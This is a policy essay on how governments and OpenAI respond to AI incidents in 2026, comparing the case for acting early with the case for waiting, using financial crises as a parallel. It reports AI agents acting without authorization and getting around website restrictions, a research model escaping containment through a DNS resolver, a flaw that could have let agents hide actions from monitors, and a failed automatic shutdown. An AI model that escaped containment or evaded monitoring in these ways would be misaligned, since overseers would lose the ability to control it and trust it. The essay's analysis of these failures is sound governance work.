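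Suppose each of the three steps has an 80 percent chance of going well if the previous ones did. Waiting then averts the large failure only 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the chance that a serious fault exists is 10 percent, waiting leaves a 4.9 percent chance of a large failure. If that failure would cause $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $49 billion.

An early rule that cost $40 billion would be worth having if it were certain to remove the fault. If it had an even chance of addressing the wrong danger, it would save only about $24 billion, less than its cost, so waiting would be better. But if the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the early rule would be worth its cost even at those odds. The case for waiting for a failure is therefore good for moderate, repairable harms and gets weaker as the damage grows.

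In finance, the first two conditions held in 1998. The third did not, because most people treated LTCM's near-collapse as the failure of one reckless fund. The fourth held only in part, since no rescue could restore the lost output.

AI has met the first condition so far, because the incidents of 2026 were numerous and fell well short of catastrophe. But they have not always been noticed promptly. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and much of this activity was found only in a review after the July attack on Hugging Face. One agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website in June, but the authorities did not hear about it until September.

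Understanding is the weakest point, as it was with LTCM. People still disagree about whether these incidents mainly reflect careless security or the aims that agents pick up in training, and each cause would require different rules. The fourth condition holds for contained agents but not for a permanent loss of control, for which there is no equivalent of a lender of last resort.

### Acting on evidence short of disaster

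Karnofsky's if-then commitments are meant to avoid the choice between acting on a guess and waiting for damage. Developers agree on safeguards in advance, and a test result triggers them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this idea by requiring safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes the framework's promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

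That trigger was met in 2026, when OpenAI concluded on August 7 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1. Between those dates, OpenAI required its strictest security for Astra and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met that standard. Even so, the company had launched the model by September 11. It was also revising the framework while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

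A threshold written in advance has the same weakness as an early rule, because somebody has to guess which danger to list. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed and that no listed threshold would have caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

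Researchers also disagree about how much evidence governments should need before they act. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should rest on evidence, because poorly supported rules can burden developers without making anyone safer. They also want policy to produce more evidence, through better disclosure by developers, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and monitoring of harm after release.

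Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to this kind of argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence too, but warn that requiring a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect dangers that are hard to study. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper lists 15 things governments could require to learn more, such as registering models, having outsiders assess them and documenting how to shut them down.

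Both camps would start with rules that bring information to light, but they disagree about who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime. The financial record supports Casper and colleagues on reporting rules. In 2007 nobody could have proved that the repo market was dangerously large, because nobody had collected the figures. If regulators had demanded proof before requiring reports, they would never have got it. Bommasani's side has the better argument on more restrictive measures, such as banning a type of model, because a mistake does more harm. The standard of proof should probably be higher for rules that could do more harm if they are mistaken.

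### OpenAI stops its own training

OpenAI's second pause of 2026 is an example of a company acting alone on evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, it had already stopped some training for two weeks. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the new safeguards, including stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watched. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

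On September 20 a research model working on an information-search task without internet access got out anyway. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the model could still reach a DNS resolver, which turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this was a top-priority alert, staff took about five times as long as their own 30-minute limit allowed.

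OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and decided not to resume training the one that had escaped. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and restarted training on October 1 with internet access blocked. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from training to release. A central control can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

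This supports reacting to small failures. The company noticed the escape the same day and stopped expensive work over an incident that seems to have done little harm. A regulator would hardly have been faster, since FSOC needs two votes and months of study to designate a firm. But the episode also shows the limits of fixing faults one at a time, because the repairs made after July did not cover the route the model used in September.

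### When the company sets the trigger

OpenAI decided what counted as a reason to pause training, whether that had happened, what would fix it and when to start again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Under OpenAI's framework, its leaders can also reject their safety advisers' recommendations, though a board committee oversees these decisions.

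Silicon Valley Bank also set its own limit on interest rate risk, and in 2022 it got back within the limit by changing its model's assumptions. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did anything similar in September. But a company under pressure from rivals can find a reasonable-sounding argument for a looser threshold or an earlier restart, and outsiders would find it hard to judge that argument.

They had little information this time. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. The two groups had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI did not announce the outside assessors in *Our first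 phase of embedded assessments* until mid-November, six weeks after training had resumed.

A pause by one company also does little to slow its competitors. Sam Altman discussed a coordinated pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be difficult. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Anthropic's call to slow down had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. A legal requirement would put every developer under the same rule, so competitors would not have to negotiate one. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do.

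American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). September's events suggest that such a law should require regular drills, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when it was needed.

The company should still be the one to pause training, because it sees the alert first and minutes matter. The decision to restart is less urgent, and an outside body could make it if it heard about the incident in time. California's 15-day reporting deadline would be too long, since OpenAI's pause lasted only 11 days. New York's 72-hour deadline would have left about a week to review the repairs before training restarted.
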